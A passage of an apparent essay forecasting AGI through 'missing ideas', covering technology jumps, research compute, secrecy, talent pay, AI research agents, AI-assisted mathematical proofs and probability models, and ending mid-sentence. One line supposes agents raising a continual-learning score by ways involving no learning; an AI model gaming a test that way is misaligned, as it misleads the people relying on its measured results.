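| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic | New technology completed its first crossing |
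| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Much larger project |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | New source of energy |
| First intercontinental missile, 1958 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | New technology completed its first crossing |
| Superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconductivity | New material |

Only the jumps from nuclear weapons and the superconductor came mainly from a recent scientific discovery. In four other cases, somebody paid for something much bigger. In most of the rest, a technology that had been improving for years became good enough to cross an ocean. Aircraft, for instance, had been improving since 1903 but didn't affect the transatlantic record until one made it all the way across.

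A small advance in AI could easily cause a large jump in research output. If a system can do 95 percent of a researcher's job, the other 5 percent may still limit the pace of research. Adding the last ability could then increase output hugely, though rivals whose systems can do 94 percent would not be far behind.

Ten events in 37 trends can't be used to estimate how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. Early in the project, Discover reported that AI Impacts was paying people $50 to $500 for good examples. The result also depends heavily on the measure chosen. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in US deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, but found at least seven such jumps in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic.

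A jump also doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years, but it lost money on passengers and its owners later used it to lay telegraph cables. Nuclear weapons are the best example in Yudkowsky's favor. According to Discover, the first ones were equal to about 6,000 years of earlier progress. The United States kept much of the work secret, but the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own bomb four years later. Building the American bomb also took about 130,000 people, far more than a small group in a basement.

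The superconductor's discoverers had much less time. Paul Chu's group in Houston submitted a paper that named ytterbium instead of yttrium. Chu said it was a typing error, but many physicists suspected he was trying to prevent leaks, and rumours about ytterbium did spread. Within weeks, a group in Beijing announced a material made from the right elements.

### How much compute a discoverer needs

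The early work on a new method often takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute the original researchers used to develop 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, could do that much calculation in about a day.

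Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under strict limits on compute or hardware. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. A quarter used almost no compute, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model over many chips, needed only a few training steps but had to run on a very large machine.

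The figures leave out failed experiments, which could account for most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. Barnett also leaves out innovations that companies kept secret and later work to confirm that an innovation still helps in a large model. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully.

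Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that used more than trivial compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the price of compute fell much more slowly. If the trend continues to 2028, the median for these innovations will be about 10^24 FLOP, or a month on 1,000 H100s. That would cost over a million dollars, which a funded startup could afford but a graduate student could not.

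A lone discoverer can therefore still find an important idea on a small budget, at least for now. Using it is a different matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe two ways in which algorithms and compute might combine. The usual assumption is

C = A × T,

where C is the capability of an AI system, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the compute used to train it. If this is right, an idea that makes algorithms 100 times better makes everybody's AI 100 times more capable by this measure, whether they have a large data centre or a small one.

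Cunningham and colleagues doubt this, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains grew with scale. As an extreme alternative, they suggest

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms now help only until A is as large as T. Beyond that point, capability stays at T² until somebody buys more compute. The table shows what happens when a new idea raises A from 100 to 10,000 (the units are arbitrary).

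| Compute (T) | Capability with the old algorithms (A = 100) | Capability with the new algorithms (A = 10,000) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10-fold |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100-fold |

A small group with 100 units of compute gains nothing from its own discovery, while a large laboratory that copies it gets the full benefit. The group could still sell the idea or use it to raise money, but someone with more chips would build the powerful AI.

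The formula is deliberately extreme, and real methods usually help at least a little at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason the past may be misleading. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed amount, they might have looked for methods that used it better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

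Byrnes and Carmack's best reply is that a group with eight chips has good reason to look for methods that large laboratories neglect, and that the brain suggests very efficient ones exist. But the record so far is against them. In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI pioneer Richard Sutton argued that AI breakthroughs had mostly come from simple methods that could use ever more compute, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. Sutton, who has worked with Carmack at Keen, agrees with him that the methods are simple, but the history Sutton describes also suggests that simple methods succeed when somebody scales them up.

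The growth rates for language models give a rough idea of how long a lead an insight could provide. Compute (4.1 times a year) and the efficiency of methods (2.83 times) together grow about 11.6 times a year. If a laboratory that is level with its rivals finds an idea with an efficiency gain of g and nobody copies it, then

lead in years = ln(g) / ln(11.6).

| Efficiency gain | Lead if nobody copies the idea |
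|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months |
| 10 | 11 months |
| 100 | 1 year and 11 months |
| 352 (the Transformer over the LSTM, at 2023 compute) | 2 years and 5 months |

A twofold gain in compute efficiency would be a major discovery, but it would put a large laboratory only a few months ahead. A small group with a hundredth of that laboratory's compute would need a hundredfold gain just to catch up.

The calculation assumes that everyone keeps advancing at the old rate. If the leader could use its AI to speed up its own research, a lead of a few months might grow. The same lead would also matter more if the whole field were moving faster.

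### How long an idea stays with its discoverer

Most of the ideas in today's models didn't stay secret for long, because their discoverers published them. Barnett traced 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and found that 12 came from outside DeepSeek. The outside share may be higher, since developers tend to cite their own work. These figures can't include ideas that DeepSeek would have used if other companies hadn't kept them secret.

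Companies have become less open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, design and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, but unconfirmed details were circulating by that summer. With o1, knowing that the approach worked was enough for rivals to follow it.

Researchers also change employers often. All eight researchers who introduced the Transformer later left Google, although one, Noam Shazeer, came back. California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some former staff from working for rivals for up to a year.

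A small team would keep a secret more easily than a large one. Suppose each person who knows an idea has a 15 percent chance each year of leaving for a rival. If ten people know it, the chance that none of them leaves within two years is 0.85^20, or about 4 percent. If only three people know it, the chance is about 38 percent. People who leave cannot legally reveal trade secrets, but they still know which approaches are worth trying.

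The time open models take to match the best private ones gives a rough upper limit on how long secrets can keep a developer ahead, since open developers lack the leaders' secrets. Fogelson and colleagues say that cheaper open models have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. Epoch AI estimated the delay at about a year in 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025, using different methods. These figures measure how soon others reach the same performance, which they may do with different ideas or by training on the private model's answers. They also cover a period in which no idea of the kind Byrnes expects appeared.

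The private laboratories are also close to each other in capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch AI's combined capability index and was three points behind on a similar one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Both companies keep their methods secret, but secrecy has not given either one a long lead, so either the secrets leak or each company keeps finding its own equivalents.

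Whether a lead in compute lasts also depends on what people want from AI. Fogelson and colleagues compare two engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be right. Cheap models will eventually be almost perfect at that, so the most expensive model won't be worth the extra money. The other engineer wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible. Tasks have no maximum length, so the developer with the most compute can stay ahead. If AGI is like a test that a system passes once, rivals will soon pass it too, but being first could matter for much longer if abilities keep growing far beyond the human level.

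A discoverer who wants a lasting lead therefore has to choose between protecting the idea and raising money for more compute. Selling the AI brings in that money, but it also shows everyone that the idea works. If the discoverer keeps the AI private, somebody has to pay for the chips in the meantime.

### The bets on individuals

Investors and employers have paid very large sums for a few researchers. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed that such offers were common. The *New York Times* later reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half that amount.

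Other researchers have raised money for their own companies. Singh reported in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* in October 2026 that *The Economist* had counted 29 such "neolabs" founded in a two-year period, which together had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is the clearest bet on one person. It reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product, revenue or published research. In July 2026, Nvidia announced an investment in SSI, reportedly of about $5 billion, and a supply of its newest chips that would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access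 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). So even the company most closely associated with a single researcher's ideas says it needs a very large computer to use them.

Nvidia said it had seen SSI's secret research and that SSI had passed significant milestones. This is some evidence that SSI has found something, because Nvidia employs people who can judge such work. But Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI would probably return Nvidia's investment by buying them.

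In late August 2026, many people came to believe that SSI was about to release its first model. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 traced how this happened in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, had said on a podcast early that month that the company planned to release a model in August. Then Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had access to a new model, which he didn't name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. The same day, the commentator Andrew Curran repeated an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

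Globes put these together and reported that SSI appeared to have found a way for a model to update its weights while reading a document. If true, this could be the last missing idea. But SSI did not release a model in August and appears not to have released one by late November. Singh's October article on neolabs describes Thinking Machines Lab's product but mentions none from SSI. The company may still have a breakthrough, but the public evidence for one is statements by people with a financial stake in the company and guesses about an unnamed model.

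The high prices are weak evidence that particular people are essential. An investor who thinks SSI has a 2 percent chance of one day being worth $1.6 trillion should be willing to value it at $32 billion. Investors could therefore pay that price while thinking SSI will almost certainly fail. They also don't seem to know whose idea will matter, since they have backed 29 groups. If each group had an independent 2 percent chance of a major breakthrough, there would be a 44 percent chance that at least one succeeded, but anyone who picked a single group in advance would probably be wrong.

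Salaries can be high for even more ordinary reasons. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $70 billion, mostly for data centres. A researcher paid $250 million over four years costs about $63 million a year, which he would recoup by making that equipment about 0.1 percent more useful. If his work affected only a tenth of the equipment, he would have to improve that tenth by about 1 percent. A good engineer could do that without a breakthrough.

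A company may also pay to keep someone away from a competitor, or to persuade other researchers that it is serious. When several companies bid for the same person, the one that most overestimates that person's value tends to win.

The price a company pays for a researcher depends on how useful that person is now, and is weak evidence of how long it would take someone else to reach the same ideas. Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought back Shazeer and licensed his company's technology. He is clearly a very valuable engineer, but that doesn't mean the Transformer would have been harder for others to find in 2017 or 2018.

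## What changes when AI systems do the research?

The arguments about lone discoverers so far assume that the discoverers are people. Research agents, AI systems that plan, code and run experiments or proofs with little human help, could affect those arguments in several ways. They might mostly add small steps, which would speed up cumulative research without supplying any idea it lacks. They might make breakthroughs themselves, which would make it matter much less whether one particular person did. Or they might let one person do the work of a laboratory, so somebody with an unusual idea would need fewer colleagues to develop it.

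### The laboratories' own figures

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May, so Claude evidently writes a lot of code for projects that people lead.

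Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the share of work Claude leads. Suppose the 26 percent refers to working time, Claude does its part instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. Research would then go about 35 percent faster. If Claude led 80 percent, research would go five times as fast, so most of the speedup comes when little work is left to automate.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. People at OpenAI also still set the company's research priorities.

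Naam points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. The comparison may understate what the agents contributed, because a shortage of chips could have limited the number of experiments, and the experiments may have become larger or better. But the comparison is still a good reason not to measure a company's progress by how much AI it uses.

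### What happened when agents worked alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. This is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please about their own questions. Still, the result fits OpenAI's description of an intern, which can do the work but needs someone to judge its worth.

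In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks. They asked it to improve an unusual image-recognition Transformer, whose attention compares the features the network has computed rather than locations in the picture. Most known techniques for image Transformers assume that attention compares locations, so the agent couldn't just reuse them. It made one change at a time, trained the network, and kept the change only if accuracy improved. It tested roughly 100 ideas, using about 2,400 hours of chip time.

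The agent's first idea produced about 80 percent of its total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. After some more quick gains, it tried dozens of ideas with little success. It started improving again after Safdar and Saadeldin let it search the research literature, although they changed several other things at the same time. Later they told it to be bolder and listed five example directions, and it tried versions of all five.

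These gains are about as concentrated as those Gundlach and colleagues found in language models, where the Transformer accounted for most of the total. But the agent started from a weak design, where the first fix often helps the most. It rediscovered several well-known results and overturned one standard design choice, which is good work but not really a breakthrough. Its final network was usable on ImageNet but not as good as the best networks.

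Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of the agent's caution on their own rule for keeping or undoing changes. An agent that keeps only immediate improvements will throw away any idea that needs two changes before it works, as well as any scale-dependent improvement that does badly in a small network, and the scale-dependent ones might be the most valuable kind. Part of the caution seems to have come from the agent itself, which avoided risks after bold ideas failed. With one run on one problem, it is hard to say how much a better rule would have helped.

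### Do thousands of agents add ability or only speed?

A laboratory can run thousands of copies of its best agent at once. In October 2026, Naam argued that this mostly adds speed. Many agents can get through many problems sooner, but he thinks the benefit of adding more agents shrinks very quickly on the hardest problems and may stop altogether.

Some well-known forecasts assume much larger benefits. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse, meaning each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the last. He admits there isn't much evidence yet.

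Some simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose every agent attempts a problem independently and has the same small chance of solving it.

| Chance that one agent succeeds | With 10,000 agents | With a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000001% | 0.1% |

If a field's problems are spread evenly over such a range of difficulty, each tenfold increase in agents will solve about the same number of additional problems, so the returns are logarithmic. But a better model could raise the chance of solving a problem from one in a trillion to one in a thousand.

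Copies of the same model are also not independent. Because they have the same training, they probably overlook many of the same things, just as rival research groups can all dismiss the same approach. Extra attempts help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. This arithmetic also leaves out cooperation between agents. A good division of labour might let a team solve a problem that no single agent could.

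The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the argument matters much while the models themselves keep improving so quickly. He seems right about forecasts of AI progress as a whole. Naam's argument counts mainly against the idea that a laboratory could get a missing breakthrough just by running a billion copies of the models it already has. Speed alone could also help a company trying to keep a lead of a few months.

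### How strong is the feedback loop?

If AI improves AI research, the resulting systems can improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues, who also modelled how algorithms and compute combine, ask when this would be enough for progress to accelerate without any more people or compute. Suppose algorithms become 1 percent better, and as a result, the improvement made each year becomes E percent larger. Then

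E = a + b × c,

where a is the direct effect of having better algorithms, b is how much they raise AI's capability, and c is how much a more capable AI speeds up research. If E is greater than 1, progress accelerates. If it is less than 1, progress gradually slows down unless somebody adds people or chips. For example, if a is 0.3, then b × c has to be more than 0.7.

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15 percent gain in AI research productivity for each additional point on Epoch AI's combined capability index. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched. At that rate, a ten-point rise in the index would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase required.

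They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the 9 percent has been rising. Naam's own tentative estimate is that the loop is five to ten times weaker than it needs to be, a much larger shortfall. The two estimates are far enough apart to suggest that little is known about the loop's strength. The loop might also weaken if agents lack the taste to choose good experiments or the chips to run them.

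A strong feedback loop could arise even if AGI is not close. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising performance on AI research benchmarks, from the broad abilities that most other work requires. Agents could keep getting better at reducing training costs while making little progress on continual learning. The loop would help find a missing idea only if agents also got better at finding ideas of that kind.

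### Navier–Stokes and the 10,000 agents

Solving a famous open problem in mathematics is a harder test of insight than routine engineering, because many capable people have already tried and failed. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven such problems. One is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to break down in a finite time.

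In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Naam, around 10,000 agents worked on it at once during an 88-hour run. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a hundred years of non-stop work for one agent. But the total doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the same model again with fewer agents.

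The agents did not choose the problem, and OpenAI had reason to think it could be solved. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, amid rumours that Anthropic was close to solving one of the prize problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on Navier–Stokes for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the two posted papers on similar breakdowns in fluid equations on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

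It is harder to say which ideas came from OpenAI's staff. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the company's recent mathematical papers name no human authors. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) still called the result a claim in late November, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treated the problem as solved. By then, Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger result.

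### Who supplied the ideas for the Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that the zeta function, which is closely related to the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at inputs whose real part is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, told Patel in March 2026 that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

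On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. He had built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The basic trick is to construct a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each point one wants to count. If the polynomial has degree D and has a zero of multiplicity at least m at each of N points, then

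N ≤ D / m.

For instance, a polynomial of degree 1,000 can have zeros of multiplicity 10 at no more than 100 points. Mathematicians find the multiplicity of a zero by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they got round this. Alpöge was combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. The replacement for multiplicity was a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude proposed using √X links to study the primes up to X, so the primes up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge wrote that tens of steps were as striking as this one, and that "Claude far outpaced me near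 the finish line".

His timeline covers less than six weeks, from a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November. The proof therefore drew on work by Stepanov, OpenAI, Alpöge and Claude, and it's hard to divide the credit further. Alpöge has not published his prompts or compute budget, and the number of agents involved is unknown. He warned in a footnote that his description of Claude's part might make no sense, because he is not yet an expert in it.

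It is unclear whether Claude could have produced the proof without Alpöge. Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but produced another new result about the zeta function. This suggests that Alpöge's guidance helped, though the final attempt also had OpenAI's October result to build on and may have used a better model. According to Quanta Magazine, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

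In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage wondered how much of Alpöge's success in proving the Riemann hypothesis came from skill and how much from access to better models and more compute. Alpöge had both. IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that he had used an internal version of Claude, which other number theorists could not have tried. He had dreamed of proving the hypothesis since at least 2014, so the model probably made the proof possible this year.

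Without Alpöge, another mathematician with a comparable model would probably have found a proof within a year or two. The best evidence is that AI companies now often reach similar results at about the same time. Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Such near-ties can exaggerate how close two groups were, because a company that hears of a rival's result may hurry to publish. Even so, two proofs within days of each other after 47 years suggest that the models mattered more than any one person.

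AI has also helped people with far fewer resources. VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old who used her laptop to run a set of AI tools that solved combinatorial conjectures. She is perhaps the closest example yet of the teenager in the 2009 LessWrong argument, but if her tools were like most, they relied on models that companies had spent large sums to train.

### What mathematicians have checked

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

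The kernel can't check whether the theorem at the top of the file is the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked this. Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people also compiled the code, and several different checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

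This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. Some recent proofs have been checked less carefully. Anthropic acknowledged that, for its VP and VNP paper, only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the mathematical claims.

Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof as a whole. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". An expert told Quanta Magazine that only the Lean code gave anyone a reason to take Alpöge's note seriously. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines, which has also passed independent checks. It is less than half a percent as long as the original, so most of the original was probably not essential. As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s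 proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

Mathematicians therefore can't yet say whether the proof contains the kind of new idea Tao had expected. It might depend on a few ideas that people can learn and use, or on more steps than any person would have had the patience to try. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, already sees the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in mathematics. That seems premature, because a specialist had to choose the approach, but the proof makes it very hard to argue that AI can only recombine routine steps.

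### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of whether an AI system can make a major discovery on its own. Developers would train it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala reports the 1911 cut-off in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

The difficulty depends heavily on the cut-off date. Einstein realised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and by 1911 he had used this principle to predict that gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces also already existed. A system with a 1911 cut-off would therefore start with the question, the guiding principle and most of the tools. With a 1906 cut-off, it would first have to see that gravity was worth working on.

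A pass would be impressive even with the later date, as long as nobody had hinted at the answer. A failure would be harder to interpret. Developers normally train systems on far more text than exists from before 1911, so the system might fail just because it had too little to learn from.

### Why success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Much of AI research can be scored. An agent can change a training method and see whether the model's loss falls, and developers can reward the agent when it does. If AGI needs only more efficiency gains of this kind, the results in mathematics are a strong reason to expect faster progress.

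But testing a new AI method is slower and less certain than checking a proof. A checker confirmed an enormous proof in 28 minutes, while a convincing test of a training method may take a thousand chips running for a month. A test on a small model is cheaper, but it can miss an improvement that appears only in larger models. Because no laboratory can afford thousands of large training runs, an agent can't test training methods at that scale the way it tests proofs, by trying thousands and keeping the one that works.

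A recent physics paper shows what can happen when a result can't be checked quickly. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to write a paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity for empty space. VentureBeat described the paper as unverified and contested. David Deutsch said that solving quantum gravity would convince him, but physicists may need years to decide whether this paper does that. The announcement also doesn't suggest that Astra chose the problem.

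Nobody has stated the requirements for continual learning or research taste as exactly as the Riemann Hypothesis. A partial remedy would be to measure the missing ability with a score. For continual learning, the score could come from a test made up of a hundred related jobs. Thousands of agents could then search for methods that raise the score, though they might also find ways to raise it that involve no learning. Someone would have to design a test that was hard to cheat, and the models METR tested were poor at designing evaluations.

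## How does the number of missing ideas change a forecast?

To predict when AGI will arrive based on missing ideas, a forecaster has to estimate how many are missing and how often the field finds one. The rate can matter as much as the number, though people argue mostly about the number.

### Guesses at the number

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, made the best-known guess. According to Guillén Torres in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy said in 1978 that AI would need five Faradays, two Maxwells and 1.7 Einsteins, but only 0.3 times as much money as the Manhattan Project. He was joking, but his list has nearly nine great scientists on it and less than a third of the bomb-builders' budget. Physicists already understood nuclear fission when that project began, so money and engineering could accomplish much of the remaining work.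 In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina criticise the many later calls for a similar effort in AI.

McCarthy's other guesses differ from this one. His draft encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1978), mentions just one missing breakthrough, a way to give programs a general view of the world. In 1984 he told Johnson, for *Machinery of the Mind*, that it might turn out that "all we lack is one Einstein", but that AI was more likely to be a slow science like genetics. In his answers for the interview *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), he said only that human-level AI would take between 5 and 500 years, because some of the conceptual problems were "not even formulated".

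The last answer was probably the best, since nobody can count the solutions to problems that nobody has stated. We can still get a rough forecast from it. If we spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time, so that 5 to 50 years is as likely as 50 to 500, and then rule out the 39 years that have passed, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is about 9 percent. This estimate leaves out everything learned about AI since 1987.

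A count can also include ideas that turn out to be unnecessary. McCarthy predicted in an encyclopedia draft that champion-level chess "without excessive computation" would require new ideas. He may have been right, but Deep Blue reached that level with a huge amount of computation. A forecaster should therefore count only the ideas that more compute can't replace, which are hard to identify in advance.

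Most recent guesses at the number of missing ideas are small. Deutsch thinks there may be one, Hassabis suspected one or two in December 2025, and Carmack said fewer than six. Even a few simple ideas could take a very long time to find. In *AI will be simple*, McCarthy joked that the hardest part of an AI textbook would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. He pointed out that Leibniz invented binary numbers, but it took another 150 years for George Boole to invent the simplest form of modern logic.

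### A worked example

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, once every five years on average. The recent landmarks on Alexander's list came at close to that rate, with an average gap of 4.7 years between modern deep learning (2010), the Transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024).

If m is the average number of breakthroughs in the period, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of having enough of them:

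- at least one: 1 − e^(−m)
- at least two: 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)
- at least three: 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2).

Over ten years, m is 2. The table also shows what happens if breakthroughs come half as often or twice as often.

| Ideas missing | One every 10 years | One every 5 years | One every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| Two | 26% | 59% | 91% |
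| Three | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| Equal weight on all four | 49% | 70% | 91% |

Someone who thinks none, one, two or three missing ideas are equally likely would therefore put the chance of having every necessary idea within ten years at 70 percent. If research agents doubled the rate of discovery, the chance would rise to 91 percent. Learning that exactly one idea was missing, with the rate unchanged, would raise it only to 86 percent.

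These are the chances of having the ideas, not of having AGI, because an idea also takes time to scale up. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer. If the last missing idea took as long to scale up, it would have to arrive within the first five years, and the 70 percent chance would fall to 49 percent, the same as if breakthroughs came half as often. Alexander expects a shorter delay. If it were two years, the chance would be 62 percent.

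But the example assumes that the field finds ideas at the same total rate no matter how many are missing. If separate groups instead pursue the ideas in parallel, and each idea takes five years on average, the chance of finding all of them within ten years is 86 percent for one missing idea, 75 percent for two and 65 percent for three. If zero, one, two and three missing ideas are equally likely, the overall chance is 81 percent.

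The example also assumes that AGI needs every breakthrough it counts. If AGI needs only half of them, the rate of useful breakthroughs halves and the answer is 49 percent again. Since so many different assumptions lead to 49 or 81 percent, I would not be surprised by any figure in between.

### The Median Group's insight model

The example takes the rate as given. One way to estimate it is to list the important insights of the past and see how quickly they came. The Median Group, a small research group, built an interactive forecasting model around insights. A forum post, *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, quotes the model's central assumption that progress in AI depends on accumulating insights. The model defines these as fundamental advances in understanding that improve a system's abilities without using more resources. This definition is meant to exclude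 gains from buying more compute, which the Median Group thinks can't keep AI advancing by itself.

The separation is hard to make in practice. For instance, the Transformer's value depended on how many chips people bought. The assumption also implies that AGI needs new insights, so anyone who gives a fair chance to "none missing" has to add that possibility separately, as in the first row of the table.

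The results also depend on what counts as one insight. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI needs a single large idea, which comes along every five years on average. Another divides the same work into ten smaller ideas that come every six months on average. Both expect to wait five years on average, but the first forecaster sees a 33 percent chance of success within two years, while the second sees less than 1 percent. Within ten years, the chances are 86 percent and more than 99 percent. Counting progress in smaller pieces makes the forecast look much more certain, but in this case the added certainty comes entirely from how the ideas are counted.

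### Davidson's repeated trials

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in 2021 that doesn't require anyone to count insights. His "semi-informative priors" treat the search for AGI as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far. Nobody knows the chance of success per trial, but each failure is a reason to think it is lower. If the chance on the very first trial was 1/k, and n trials have failed, then

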